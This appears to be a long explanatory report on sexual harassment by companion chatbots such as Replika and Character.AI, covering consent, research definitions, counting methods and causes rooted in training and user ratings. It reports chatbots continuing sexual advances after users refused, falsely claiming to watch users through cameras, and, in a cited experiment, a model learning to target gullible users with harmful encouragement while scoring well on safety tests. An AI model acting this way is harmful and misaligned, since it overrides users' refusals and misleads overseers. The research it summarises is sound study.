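# Sexual Content and Harassment by Chatbots: Telling Consensual Roleplay from Abuse

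## Sexual roleplay with chatbots and the point at which it becomes abuse

Some adults use chatbots for sexual roleplay, also called erotic roleplay, in which the user and the chatbot speak and act as characters in an imagined sexual scene. The same chatbots have also sent sexual messages to people who never invited them or who had told the chatbot to stop, including children. Companies, researchers and lawmakers are trying to tell the two apart, so that adults can have the roleplay they want and nobody else receives sexual messages.

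Two short exchanges show why consensual roleplay can be hard to tell from abuse. In the first, an adult roleplaying a date tells the chatbot that they would like the evening to turn physical. The chatbot replies that its character can't hold back any longer and leans in for a kiss. In the second, the user is describing a dinner that the two characters are cooking when the chatbot makes a pass. The user types that they don't like it and that it should stop. The chatbot apologises, but a few lines later it sends the same message as in the first exchange.

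The exchanges are invented, but real users have described both unwanted and wanted sexual content. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) is an interview and diary study of 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had dated a chatbot. One participant, a 21-year-old woman, was typing about dinner when her companion made advances. It apologised when she told it to stop, then started again. Another, a 24-year-old man, was drawn to one service because it let him make explicit images and two others did not. Someone who saw only the chatbot's last message from either invented exchange could not tell which exchange was abusive. That depends on what the user said beforehand, and sometimes on a fact that isn't in the text, such as the user's age.

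Users complain about both too much sexual content and too little. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss Character.AI, a service where users write and share characters. Some posters were annoyed or upset at how easily characters steered a conversation toward sex, but complaints of too little were far more common. *Technically Love* (2026), another study of Reddit posts, found the same split, and few people who wrote about the sexual side of a relationship with a chatbot thought its behaviour was about right. Sex is also a smaller part of the public conversation than its reputation suggests. It was the main topic of under 8 percent of the relationship posts in *Me and My Bot* (2026), while companionship and romance were each the main topic of roughly six times as many. The figure for sex is probably too low,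 since some of the forums ban explicit material and the researchers gave each post only one topic.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Companies build companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI has millions of characters written by users. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are for many tasks. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by purpose, with companions meant to form a long-term emotional bond and general-purpose chatbots meant mostly to help users get something done. But people also have romances with general-purpose chatbots. Five of the 16 people in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had theirs with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek.

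Both kinds work in much the same way, using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how writing tends to continue and that replies by continuing the text it is given. Companies often train the model further for their own purposes. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) reports that character services commonly do this to keep characters consistent and to loosen restrictions, including those on explicit dialogue.

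*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model to an improvisational actor who starts with no fixed part, and says the range of characters it might be playing narrows as the conversation goes on. To narrow that range early, a service gives the model a persona, the character that the chatbot is instructed to play. On Character.AI, the person who creates a character must write a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The service feeds this text to the model, and the greeting is usually the first message in the chat. Persona instructions can conflict with other instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, app developers and users when they conflict.

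With each new message, the model also processes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. A user's "stop" is text like everything else in that window, including the persona, the greeting and perhaps a hundred lines of flirtation, and it changes the next reply only as far as the model's training gives it weight. In a long conversation it may also drop out of the window, which is one reason services can sell larger windows to subscribers, as Wei and colleagues report many do.

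Many companion chatbots also have a stored memory, made up of notes about the user that the software saves and later gives back to the model. Users find it touching when this memory works. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* took her companion's recall of small details from days before as a sign that he cared. But the memory is unreliable. Reddit users in *Technically Love* complained of chatbot partners who forgot their names, and a chatbot can just as easily forget a boundary that a user set last week.

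An input filter checks what the user writes, and an output filter checks the model's reply. Some filters are lists of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, programs that assign a message or a conversation to a category such as sexual or harassing. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Users notice filters mostly when they make mistakes. On Character.AI, a filter might cut off a reply halfway through a scene that the user was enjoying. Yet the word filter on the character-creation page let through a character whose description called him a paedophile. Kieserman and colleagues reported that character to the company, and it was still up several months later.

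### Who started it

Initiation refers to whether the user or the chatbot first introduces the sexual or harmful element. Zhang and colleagues use it to sort harmful conversations with Replika. They call a chatbot a perpetrator if it introduces the harm and carries it out, and a facilitator if it joins in something the user began. The distinction matters for blame, and it is easy to apply when a user is talking about homework and the chatbot proposes sex.

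It is harder to say who initiated a sexual advance when the chatbot plays a persona. Of the 1,468 most popular Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined, 63 percent had text that set up an intimate relationship with the user. One of them, with about 25 million interactions, casts the user as the assistant to a chief executive who scolds and smirks from the start. If that character makes an advance in its second message, the chatbot has literally initiated it, but a stranger wrote the premise and the user chose the character from a list. Reddit users disagreed about who was responsible in such cases, with some blaming the company, others the character's creator and others the person chatting.

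Who started the sexual content also doesn't determine whether it was welcome. One poster wanted a character to fall in love with them, but not after a single compliment, and would have welcomed an advance from the chatbot later. Someone else may start an erotic scene and then want it to end. In both cases, whether the content was welcome depends on what the user had agreed to and when.

### Consent when one party is software

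Sexual roleplay between two people requires the consent of both, but a chatbot cannot give consent. Mulert (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, makes this point about sex robots in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*. Assuming they are not conscious, they can simulate consent or refusal but can neither grant nor withhold it. Mulert adds that this incapacity is a moral problem only in a being whose consent matters. Any sexual contact with a child is abuse because a child cannot consent, while a sock's inability to consent raises no moral problem. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) also mentions the argument that a system that feels nothing does not need to consent.

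In a conversation with a chatbot, "consent" means the user's agreement to receive sexual content. A user who agrees to a romance has not necessarily agreed to explicit content, and can withdraw consent at any time. Some researchers would hold chatbots to the stricter standard of affirmative consent, under which silence or failure to object does not count as agreement.

That agreement can be hard to judge from the text because characters can refuse things that their players want. Mulert discusses consensual non-consent, a practice in which adult partners act out a scene of force that they have negotiated beforehand. They agree on how to treat a "no" spoken within the scene and choose a safeword that ends the scene immediately. If a partner ignores the safeword, the scene becomes an assault. Some users want similar scenes from a chatbot. They treat a character's "no" as part of the story and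 write out of character, as themselves, when they want to refuse. Many other people who type "no" to a chatbot have never heard of this distinction and mean the word as a real refusal.

### Four situations that are easily confused

Arguments about sexual chatbots often treat four situations as one problem: an adult gets the sexual roleplay they asked for, a chatbot makes or continues an unwanted advance, the user is a minor, or the scene depicts a child or a real person. The source of the wrong, if there is any, is different in each situation.

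When an adult asks a chatbot for a sexual scene and gets it, the roleplay is consensual. Posters studied in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had fairly ordinary reasons for wanting such content. They valued being able to shape it to their own taste and having a private place for interests they feared others would condemn. The study also found 23 posts describing sexual use that had become compulsive, which raises concern about the users' welfare but doesn't show that their wishes were overridden.

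Mulert objects on different grounds, arguing that simulating a rape is wrong in itself because it disrespects people who are raped. A couple can redeem the simulation by negotiating it carefully, Mulert argues, but a lone user with a machine cannot. Mulert extends the argument from robots to human-machine simulations in general, so it would condemn some of what adults request from chatbots. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how far acting out a wrong differs from writing or reading about one. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users themselves were uneasy about which scenes of coercion or taboo relationships were acceptable. Even if Mulert is right, the simulation wrongs survivors and others at risk of sexual violence but does not abuse the user.

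A chatbot's sexual advance lacks the user's consent if the user never invited it or if the chatbot carries on after a refusal. Hundreds of people complained of such behaviour in reviews of Replika. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, call it harassment while accepting that software has no intent to intimidate. The severity varies widely. For one Character.AI user, an unprompted advance merely spoiled the immersion, while another posted a screenshot of a coercive scene with a trigger warning for sexual assault. Persistence seems to make things worse. A 20-year-old woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her chatbot companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex, and it replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

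A minor's request for sexual roleplay does not make it consensual, because a child lacks the capacity to consent to it. The transcript may look exactly like a willing adult's, so a system that checks only for refusals or signs of enthusiasm would miss the problem. The difference is the user's age, which may not be available to the software. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts romantic or sexualised roleplay among the higher-risk areas for under-18s, alongside self-harm and dangerous activities.

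A scene that depicts a child or a real person involves someone outside the conversation, and the user cannot consent on their behalf. Chatbot personas are often based on real people. Character.AI has hosted versions of Elon Musk, and the chief executive character with 25 million interactions is named after Jungkook, a South Korean pop singer. A user may willingly engage in erotic roleplay with such a character, but the singer has not consented to it.

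An invented child is not an actual individual, so the case against sexual roleplay involving one has to rest on harm or disrespect to actual children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits under-age sexual roleplay and stories that put minors in sexual situations, with no exception for fiction. One practical reason is that the company has caught users uploading real abuse images as part of a fictional roleplay.

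A single conversation can fall under more than one of these headings. Among the popular Character.AI characters with a stated age, 21 percent included someone aged 13 to 17. Many of those characters belong to harmless school stories, but teenagers could also use the service at the time. A 15-year-old user in an erotic scene with a 15-year-old character is a minor receiving sexual content and is also taking part in a scene that depicts a minor.

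Researchers also classify these situations differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues' category of sexual misconduct includes advances that continued after a refusal, sexual conversations involving minors, and messages that make light of unethical sexual practices. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 test questions to characters on 16 services, and did not count sexual answers as unsafe when they came from characters meant to produce adult content. That exemption makes sense for an adult who chose such a character on purpose, but it would also cover the same answer to a 14-year-old or to someone who had just asked the character to stop.

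## How researchers define and count sexual harassment by chatbots

Two 2025 studies tried to count sexual harassment by the companion chatbot Replika. Zhang and colleagues used screenshots of conversations posted on Reddit, while Namvarpour and colleagues used reviews from Google's app store. A screenshot shows what the chatbot wrote, but only the few lines that someone chose to share. Reviews include accounts from people who would never post a screenshot, but most are only a sentence or two, and researchers have to take the reviewer's word for what happened.

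### What each study counted

Zhang and colleagues' category of sexual misconduct includes an unwanted sexual remark or advance if the user openly expresses discomfort, refuses or asks the chatbot to stop. In one of their examples, Replika acts out grabbing and kissing the user, the user types "stop", and Replika asks whether it should stop. An advance that the user silently ignored may not count. The parts of the category about minors and about making light of unethical sex don't require an objection, so a scene with an under-age character counts even if the user asked for it.

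Namvarpour and colleagues classified reviews as complaints of harassment if they described any unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that "makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated". The user doesn't need to have refused an advance, so an angry review from someone who deleted the app after a single unprompted advance would count.

After reading the complaints, the researchers proposed a broader definition of what they call AI-induced sexual harassment. They define it as unwanted, unwelcome and inappropriate sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile digital environment, violates the user's boundaries or causes emotional distress. Any one of these effects is enough, so a chatbot that ignores a clearly stated boundary would qualify even if the user was only mildly irritated. The rule for sorting reviews might have excluded such a case.

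The definition covers three forms of harassment, adapted from research on harassment between people. Gender harassment is content that reinforces harmful stereotypes, treats people as sexual objects or is otherwise sexually inappropriate. Unwanted sexual attention means starting or continuing explicit conversations despite the user's objections. Sexual coercion means pressuring users into explicit exchanges, for example by persisting with a roleplay or charging for the next step.

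The reviews contain plenty of evidence of unwanted sexual attention, but much less of gender harassment. The researchers labelled the reviews with 13 codes, none of which is about stereotypes. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 audit of companion apps, offers more direct evidence. Its annotators recorded 55 instances of stereotyping and erotica, ranging from assumptions about the user to sexually explicit messages. One app promoted explicit messages through push notifications, and the annotators couldn't always tell whether a person or an AI had written them.

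Sexual coercion is the most debatable of the three. Between people, it usually means making a job, a grade or some other benefit depend on sex. Namvarpour and colleagues see a resemblance in users who relied on Replika for emotional support and put up with its advances to keep it. The comparison is reasonable for a lonely person who feels unable to leave, but weaker for Replika's offers of paid photos, which users could decline. Those offers may have been manipulative, but calling a sales tactic "coercion" makes it sound much worse than it is. The paper doesn't report how many complaints involved each form.

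### Counting harm in screenshots

Zhang and colleagues downloaded posts made between March 2017 and March 2023 in Reddit's largest Replika community. They ran text-recognition software on 40,243 images and discarded 4,853 that contained no usable text, which left 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Replika's messages appear on the left of the screen and the user's on the right, so the software could identify who wrote each message. Each excerpt came with the user's post, which sometimes explained the context or described how the user felt.

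Two researchers labelled 2,000 randomly selected excerpts by hand. They started with existing lists of AI harms, but these focused on outcomes such as financial loss and left out manipulation, infidelity and sexual harassment. Their final list was based on what the chatbot did and had 13 harmful behaviours in six groups.

To test the new list, both researchers labelled the same 400 excerpts. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Their kappa was above 0.67 in every category. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then labelled the remaining 33,390 excerpts. Its kappa was 0.66 against the human labels for the original 2,000 excerpts and 0.75 in a later check of 30 excerpts from each category. Those scores are acceptable for identifying broad patterns, but many individual labels could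 still be wrong.

The model may also have overcounted harm. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 (23 percent) of the 2,000 excerpts they labelled themselves, while the total for the whole collection was 10,371 (29 percent). A random sample of that size should have come much closer to the overall figure.

The paper's breakdown of the results covers 10,314 harmful instances, slightly fewer than the total in its text:

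| Group | Share of harmful instances | Behaviours in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False or misleading claims, including claims about the chatbot itself |
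| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Invading the user's privacy, or implying that it has done so |

Less than half of the 34.3 percent is sexual harassment, which is grouped with other behaviour such as Replika proposing a bank robbery and acting out a shooting. Sexual misconduct accounts for 1,678 instances, or 16.3 percent of the harmful ones. Among the 13 behaviours, only misinformation was more common, and some of that was minor, such as Replika mistaking the French Open for a golf tournament.

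Sexual misconduct made up about 4.7 percent of the 35,390 excerpts. The share that involved unwanted advances is unknown, because the paper groups them with conversations involving minors and messages that trivialise abuse. Some sexual content is also in other categories, such as infidelity, which includes Replika describing sexual activity with someone other than the user.

The examples show that unwanted advances were part of the total. Some people who thought of Replika as a friend reported that it kept flirting aggressively after they had rejected it. One user told it plainly that they weren't interested in having sex with it, but it persisted. The user commented on Reddit that these chatbots needed to learn about consent.

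### Counting complaints in reviews

Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short reviews because these lacked context, and long ones to limit the cost of processing them with a language model. They then kept the 35,105 reviews that sentiment-analysis software classified as negative.

Two people labelled a sample of 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly on which ones were about harassment. The researchers tried two OpenAI models on the same sample. GPT-4 matched the human labels slightly better, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was much cheaper, so they used that one. It flagged 1,040 of the 35,105 negative reviews as complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and kept 800.

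This hand check removed the false alarms but did not recover complaints that the model had missed. Apart from the test sample, nobody read the roughly 34,000 negative reviews that the model had not flagged. Complaints in mostly favourable reviews, and long accounts of exactly what the chatbot had done, could have been dropped at an earlier step. The store therefore probably contained more than 800 complaints, though nobody knows how many more.

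The researchers then labelled the context of each complaint. They tested their codes on three batches of reviews until their labels agreed well enough, and one researcher labelled the rest. In 177 complaints (22.1 percent), the user described persistent sexual behaviour, often after clear refusals. One reviewer had told Replika that they were in a relationship, and it answered that it would tie them up anyway.

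Another 317 complaints, or 39.6 percent, were too short to classify. A complaint that only asks the company to stop the app from "abusing sexually" leaves out whether the user had refused and what they had been doing beforehand. Among the 483 complaints with enough detail, the share describing persistence rises to 37 percent. Others described unwanted photos, failed stop commands or roleplay that made the user uncomfortable. A single review could have several codes.

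These percentages are easy to misquote. Drexel University, the researchers' own university, reported in *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* that 22 percent of users had experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries. The correct figure is 22 percent of the 800 complaints, or 177 reviewers. Replika has more than 10 million registered users, so 22 percent of users would be over two million people.

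### Who started it and how directly the chatbot took part

Perpetrator and facilitator are two of the four roles that Zhang and colleagues describe. A chatbot's role depends on who introduced the harm and on whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or allowed it:

| Role | Who introduced the harm | What the chatbot did | Example involving Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Chatbot | Carried it out | It tells a user that they are a failure |
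| Instigator | Chatbot | Encouraged it or made it seem normal | It remarks that it likes smoking and has always found it cool |
| Facilitator | User | Joined in or helped | A user smokes cannabis in a roleplay, and it passes them more |
| Enabler | User | Approved, or failed to object | A user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and it replies that it loves him too |

The same roles can apply to sexual content. A chatbot is a perpetrator if it makes an uninvited advance, an instigator if it suggests that the user pressure a reluctant partner into sex, and an enabler if it approves when the user raises that idea. It is a facilitator if it plays along when a user starts a sexual scene with an under-age character.

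The facilitator example is harmful because it involves an under-age character. Without that character, something else would have to make the scene wrong. If an adult starts an ordinary erotic scene and the chatbot joins in, the chatbot has not facilitated any harm. The roles describe how a chatbot contributed to an exchange that someone has already judged harmful, so researchers can't use them to decide whether a sexual exchange was abusive.

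It can also be hard to decide which role the chatbot played. In one roleplay, a user began by falling to the ground, and Replika responded by pretending to shoot them in the head. The researchers treat Replika as the perpetrator because it introduced the violence, even though the user had started the scene. In another, Replika arrived with beer and cocaine, and the user made their own character overdose and die. The researchers classify Replika as an instigator, which seems right for the drugs, but the user introduced the death.

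The paper suggests different remedies depending on the chatbot's role in the harm. If the chatbot starts it, the company might need to examine the chatbot's training data and design. If users usually start it, the company might do better to detect harmful conversations and intervene. But the researchers don't report how many cases fell into each role, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,678 instances of sexual misconduct began with an unprompted advance and how many grew out of a scene the user had started.

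### How users reacted

The reviewers described discomfort, disgust and anger, both at the chatbot and at the company behind it. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika threatened to chase them. Another, who had downloaded the app to help with anxiety, wrote that it had traumatised them.

Others were disappointed that Replika had failed them as a platonic companion (39 reviews) or that its sexual behaviour had got in the way of support (24 reviews). One user was upset about a boyfriend and wanted a friend to talk to, but Replika sent romantic selfies. Some long-standing users missed an earlier version that they had used almost like a therapist.

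Fear of surveillance made some of these experiences worse. Replika sent several people messages claiming that it was watching or recording them through their cameras. Namvarpour and colleagues think these claims were probably hallucinations, false statements that language models sometimes generate. But some reviewers believed the claims, and a few became convinced that company employees were typing the messages. Someone who believes that may experience a sexual message as harassment by a real stranger. Worries about privacy or children using the app appeared in 111 reviews (13.9 percent).

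The reviews are good evidence that some people were badly upset, but they don't show how many users were or for how long. Reviewers mentioned their feelings only if they wanted to, and the researchers suggest using diary studies to learn more. Zhang and colleagues found no reaction in many of the Reddit posts they studied, so they counted potential harm, where a message could have hurt someone, as well as actual harm. They also suggest that abusive companions could damage people's ability to form relationships, but they didn't test this.

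### Whether software can harass someone

Namvarpour and colleagues sorted reviews using a definition of harassment that depends on the user's experience and leaves out intent. People usually think of harassment as something one person does to another on purpose, and in reviewing earlier research, they too describe online sexual harassment as intentional behaviour. A chatbot doesn't fit that description, and the researchers attribute Replika's behaviour to flawed training data and poor design.

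There is a good argument for defining harassment without requiring intent. A person who has repeatedly said no and then receives another sexual message has the same reason to be upset whether or not anyone meant to upset them. The reviewers' disgust, anger and fear also resembled the reactions of people harassed online by humans. And researchers can often see from a conversation that a user objected, while intent can be hard to establish even when the harasser is human.

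If harassment is defined by the recipient's experience, the same message can be harassment for one person and not for another. One may have consented to it and the other not, so a definition that ignored this difference would miss what separates roleplay from abuse.

The definition works less well for people who don't recognise that something is wrong. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, warned that teenagers may not see age-inappropriate content as a problem or may come to see it as normal. A 13-year-old who enjoys a sexual conversation with a chatbot would not complain of harassment, but the conversation would still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' category can include that case because it doesn't require a minor to object.

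Another objection is that the word "harassment" makes the software sound like the culprit. Zhang and colleagues go further than Namvarpour and colleagues, describing a chatbot in the perpetrator role as directly responsible for the harm. A company could use that description to blame its chatbot's independence, an excuse Namvarpour and colleagues reject. Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead their study, told Drexel University that the behaviour probably came from training on users' conversations without screening out harmful ones, and that it was not a malfunction. In *Uncovering Contradictions in Human-AI Interactions* (2024), an earlier analysis of Replika reviews, Razi and Namvarpour also criticised the unrealistic expectation that users would train the chatbot to behave.

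"Harassment" is therefore a fair description of what happened to these users, but it doesn't settle who was to blame. Comparing a chatbot to a human harasser can also understate the scale of the problem, because a person usually targets particular people, while a single chatbot can send unwanted advances to thousands of users at once.

### How often it happens

Neither study of Replika can show how likely a user is to receive an unwanted sexual message. The 4.7 percent from Reddit is a share of excerpts that people thought were worth posting, and people are more likely to post an odd or upsetting conversation than a dull one. The 800 complaints in the app store amount to 2.3 percent of the negative reviews the researchers screened, 0.5 percent of all the reviews they collected and less than 0.01 percent of Replika's registered users. None of these percentages is a rate of harassment, which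 researchers could calculate only from a known number of users or conversations, including those that nobody complained about.

The evidence is also old and comes from one product, Replika. The Reddit data end in March 2023 and the reviews in October 2023. In August 2021, Replika was using a modified version of GPT-2, a model far less capable than today's. Newer models follow conversations much better, but a companion built on one may still ignore a refusal.

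Later studies of Reddit include other companions but have similar problems. *Technically Love* examined 3,292 posts from 2017 to 2025 and placed 20.2 percent of them in a group about risky or undesired chatbot behaviour. That group includes unsolicited sexual advances, but also nonsensical replies and chatbots that seemed to have minds of their own, and the study didn't count the advances separately. It kept only posts from people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot, so it largely excluded those who had only wanted a friend. Almost 94 percent of the posts came from five communities devoted to Replika or Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues didn't say how many people were in the small group who complained of unwanted sexual content on Character.AI.

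Surveys are better for estimating a rate because they also reach people with nothing to complain about. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, conducted for the country's online safety regulator. Among the 1,047 teenagers who had used a chatbot of any kind, 7 percent had received nude or sexual images from one or had chatted with one about kissing or sex. The figure for chat alone was 4 percent.

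Those percentages include content that the teenagers had asked for, and the researchers don't know how much was unsolicited. They also combine general-purpose chatbots, which 78 percent of all the children surveyed had used, with companions, a very different product that only 8 percent had used. The rate among companion users could be considerably higher than 7 percent. The children came from a commercial survey panel, through their parents, and the researchers warn that some may have hidden their use of companions.

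American surveys have produced larger numbers by asking broader questions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* drew on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teenagers, in which 34 percent of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to Axios. But an insult or a creepy remark could have made them uncomfortable as easily as a sexual advance.

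A larger American survey asked 3,466 teenagers about 13 kinds of harmful experience. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1 percent had experienced at least one. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives this as a share of those who had used chatbots, though the university's summary in one place describes it as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. On Gallagher's reading, the figure is about 28 percent of all the teenagers, since 60.2 percent had used a chatbot. Nearly a third of users reported requests for personal information that made them uncomfortable, the most common complaint the university mentions. Some teenagers described inappropriate conversations, but the summary gives no separate figure for sexual advances.

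All three surveys are about young people, but *Technically Love* cites surveys in which as many as 19 percent of American adults had used AI for romantic or sexual purposes. A survey of these adults could ask whether a chatbot had ever sent them an unwanted sexual message, and whether it stopped when they objected.

Researchers can calculate a rate per session from conversations that users donate. *The Rise of AI Companions* used this method and found romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0 percent of donated sessions. That figure covers only people willing to share their chats, and it includes roleplay they wanted. The same method could measure unwanted content if donors marked unwelcome messages.

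Experiments can also produce a rate, because researchers decide how many conversations to hold and what the simulated user wants. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI, collected 1,586 pairs of messages, and judged 35.7 percent of the chatbot's responses harmful. That figure covers all kinds of harm, and some of the simulated users expressed harmful beliefs or risky intentions, so it is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. The harm often came from the chatbot supporting and echoing what the simulated user had said, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' enabler role than to their perpetrator role.

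A similar experiment could test for unwanted advances more directly. Some simulated users could ask only for friendship, while others could begin a romance and later tell the chatbot to stop. Researchers could then count the conversations in which the chatbot sent a sexual message that the user had ruled out. This would give a rate for each chatbot under known conditions, though only data from real users could show how often those conditions arise.

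## Why chatbots turn conversations sexual without being asked

A chatbot may make a sexual advance because its training text contained a lot of flirtation, because users rewarded flirtatious replies, because its persona or a scripted message called for one, or because the company sells intimacy. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same message. Most of the evidence comes from Replika, whose chief executive and engineers have publicly described how they built it. Outside researchers have had to rely on those accounts and on reviews, and could not change one possible cause to see how it affected the advances.

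### What the model learned from other people's conversations

If lonely or affectionate messages in a language model's training text often got flirtatious replies, the model will sometimes flirt with a user who writes something similar, even if nobody at the company that made it intended this.

Replika says in its company blog post *Creating a safe Replika experience* that its training set contains more than 100 million dialogues. The company began with text from the open web and later added feedback from its own users. It acknowledges that sites such as Twitter and Reddit contain plenty of rude and unethical conversation, which a model also learns.

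In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Fedorenko described replacing GPT-3, which the company rented from OpenAI, with GPT-2, an older and smaller model it could run itself. The team trained GPT-2 further on conversations from Twitter, where people flirt with willing partners and also pester strangers. A model that learns to predict the next reply can learn both behaviors.

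Fedorenko's slides also suggest why some advances resumed after a refusal. To keep the system fast, the team capped the length of the model's input and output, and considered 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words) enough. If the cap applied to the conversation so far, a user's "no" would have dropped out of the input after a few messages.

Training text explains how a chatbot can flirt better than it explains why a particular chatbot flirts so often. Neither Replika's post nor Fedorenko's talk gives the share of the data that was sexual, and similar web text goes into almost every language model. Companies can also train some habits out. Replika's staff wrote a few hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism and sexual abuse, and the company reports that training on them worked "reasonably well in short contexts". Its post doesn't discuss unprompted advances, but it describes software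 that labels every message as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or about self-harm. The company therefore had a way to detect romantic messages and could in principle have kept them from people who wanted a friend.

### How ratings can turn one group's taste into everyone's

Fedorenko's team judged each version of the model by its share of upvotes. The company had kept GPT-3's old replies and users' votes on them, so the team trained the new model on the upvoted ones. Fedorenko said the new model was better than GPT-3.

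This kind of training could produce unwanted advances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 percent of users enjoy a flirtatious reply and rate it +1, while the other 70 percent mildly dislike it and rate it −0.2. The average rating is (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × −0.2) = +0.16. If everyone rates a plain, friendly reply 0, training that maximises the average rating will favour flirtation for everyone, including the 70 percent who dislike it.

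The outcome depends on how the company combines the ratings. If it asked each user to choose between the two replies, the plain one would win by 70 to 30, and the people who wanted flirtation wouldn't get it. A share of upvotes counts only the people who vote. For example, 1,000 users might receive the flirtatious reply. Of the 300 who like it, 200 press thumbs up. Of the 700 who dislike it, 50 press thumbs down and the rest ignore it or delete the app. The reply gets 80 percent upvotes, although most of the people who received it didn't want it.

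A model that trains only on upvoted replies also learns nothing directly from downvotes. This may partly explain why one reviewer's Replika kept trying to start a relationship however often the reviewer downvoted it. Downvotes probably had some effect outside training, since the company says it monitors them, along with a flag for offensive messages, when it compares versions.

Some evidence suggests that many users liked flirtation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview from early 2023, Replika's chief executive estimated that perhaps 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner, most of them men. Some of these users may not have wanted sexual messages, but the estimate makes the 30 percent in the example plausible. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, a group more likely to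 start offensive conversations with chatbots. They warn that training on these users' feedback could produce a chatbot that suits other people badly.

There is no published record of how users rated sexual replies. In the interview, Kuyda spoke of users who "pull" the product toward sex. When the interviewer asked whether their data was changing the chatbot's behaviour for others, she said that people who want different things need different apps, which didn't answer the question. Replika's blog post comes closer to an admission. It says that votes can lead the model to put likability ahead of accuracy and to agree too much with users, but it doesn't say whether the same applies to flirting.

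### Training for each user or each setting

*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training AI companions, argues that people's preferences differ too much for a population-wide average to be a good guide. A company could instead train on each user's own ratings. In the example, the 30 percent would receive flirtation and rate it +1, the 70 percent would receive plain replies and rate them 0, and the average would rise from +0.16 to +0.30. New users haven't rated anything yet, so the company would still have to choose how the chatbot treats them on the first day.

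It could also average the ratings separately for each relationship setting. Suppose 30 of 100 users choose a romantic partner and 70 choose a friend. If 25 of the romantic group and 5 of the friend group like flirtation, its average rating is +0.8 in the romantic setting and about −0.11 in the friend setting. Training would then favour flirtation in the romantic setting and plain replies in the friend setting. The five people who wanted a flirtatious friend would have to change their setting, which seems fair because it spares the other 65 flirtation they don't want.

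Even without separate training, a model may learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans. Within a few rounds of training, the model went from giving sensible advice to encouraging drug use and violence.

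The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users reward such encouragement. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

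The experiment didn't involve sexual content, and real users may not behave like simulated ones. But it suggests that, in the rating example, flirtation would spread to everyone only if the model couldn't tell the two groups apart. A model that could might flirt only with people who enjoy it, which would be an improvement, or with people who are too attached to object. Training on each user's own ratings has the same weakness. A lonely user may upvote an advance they later regret, and a chatbot shouldn't send a 14-year-old more advances because they upvoted one.

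### Training for engagement

Most users never rate a message, so companies also learn from what people do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted how real users would react to a reply. Meta used two of those predictions to help select replies for the next round of training: whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up.

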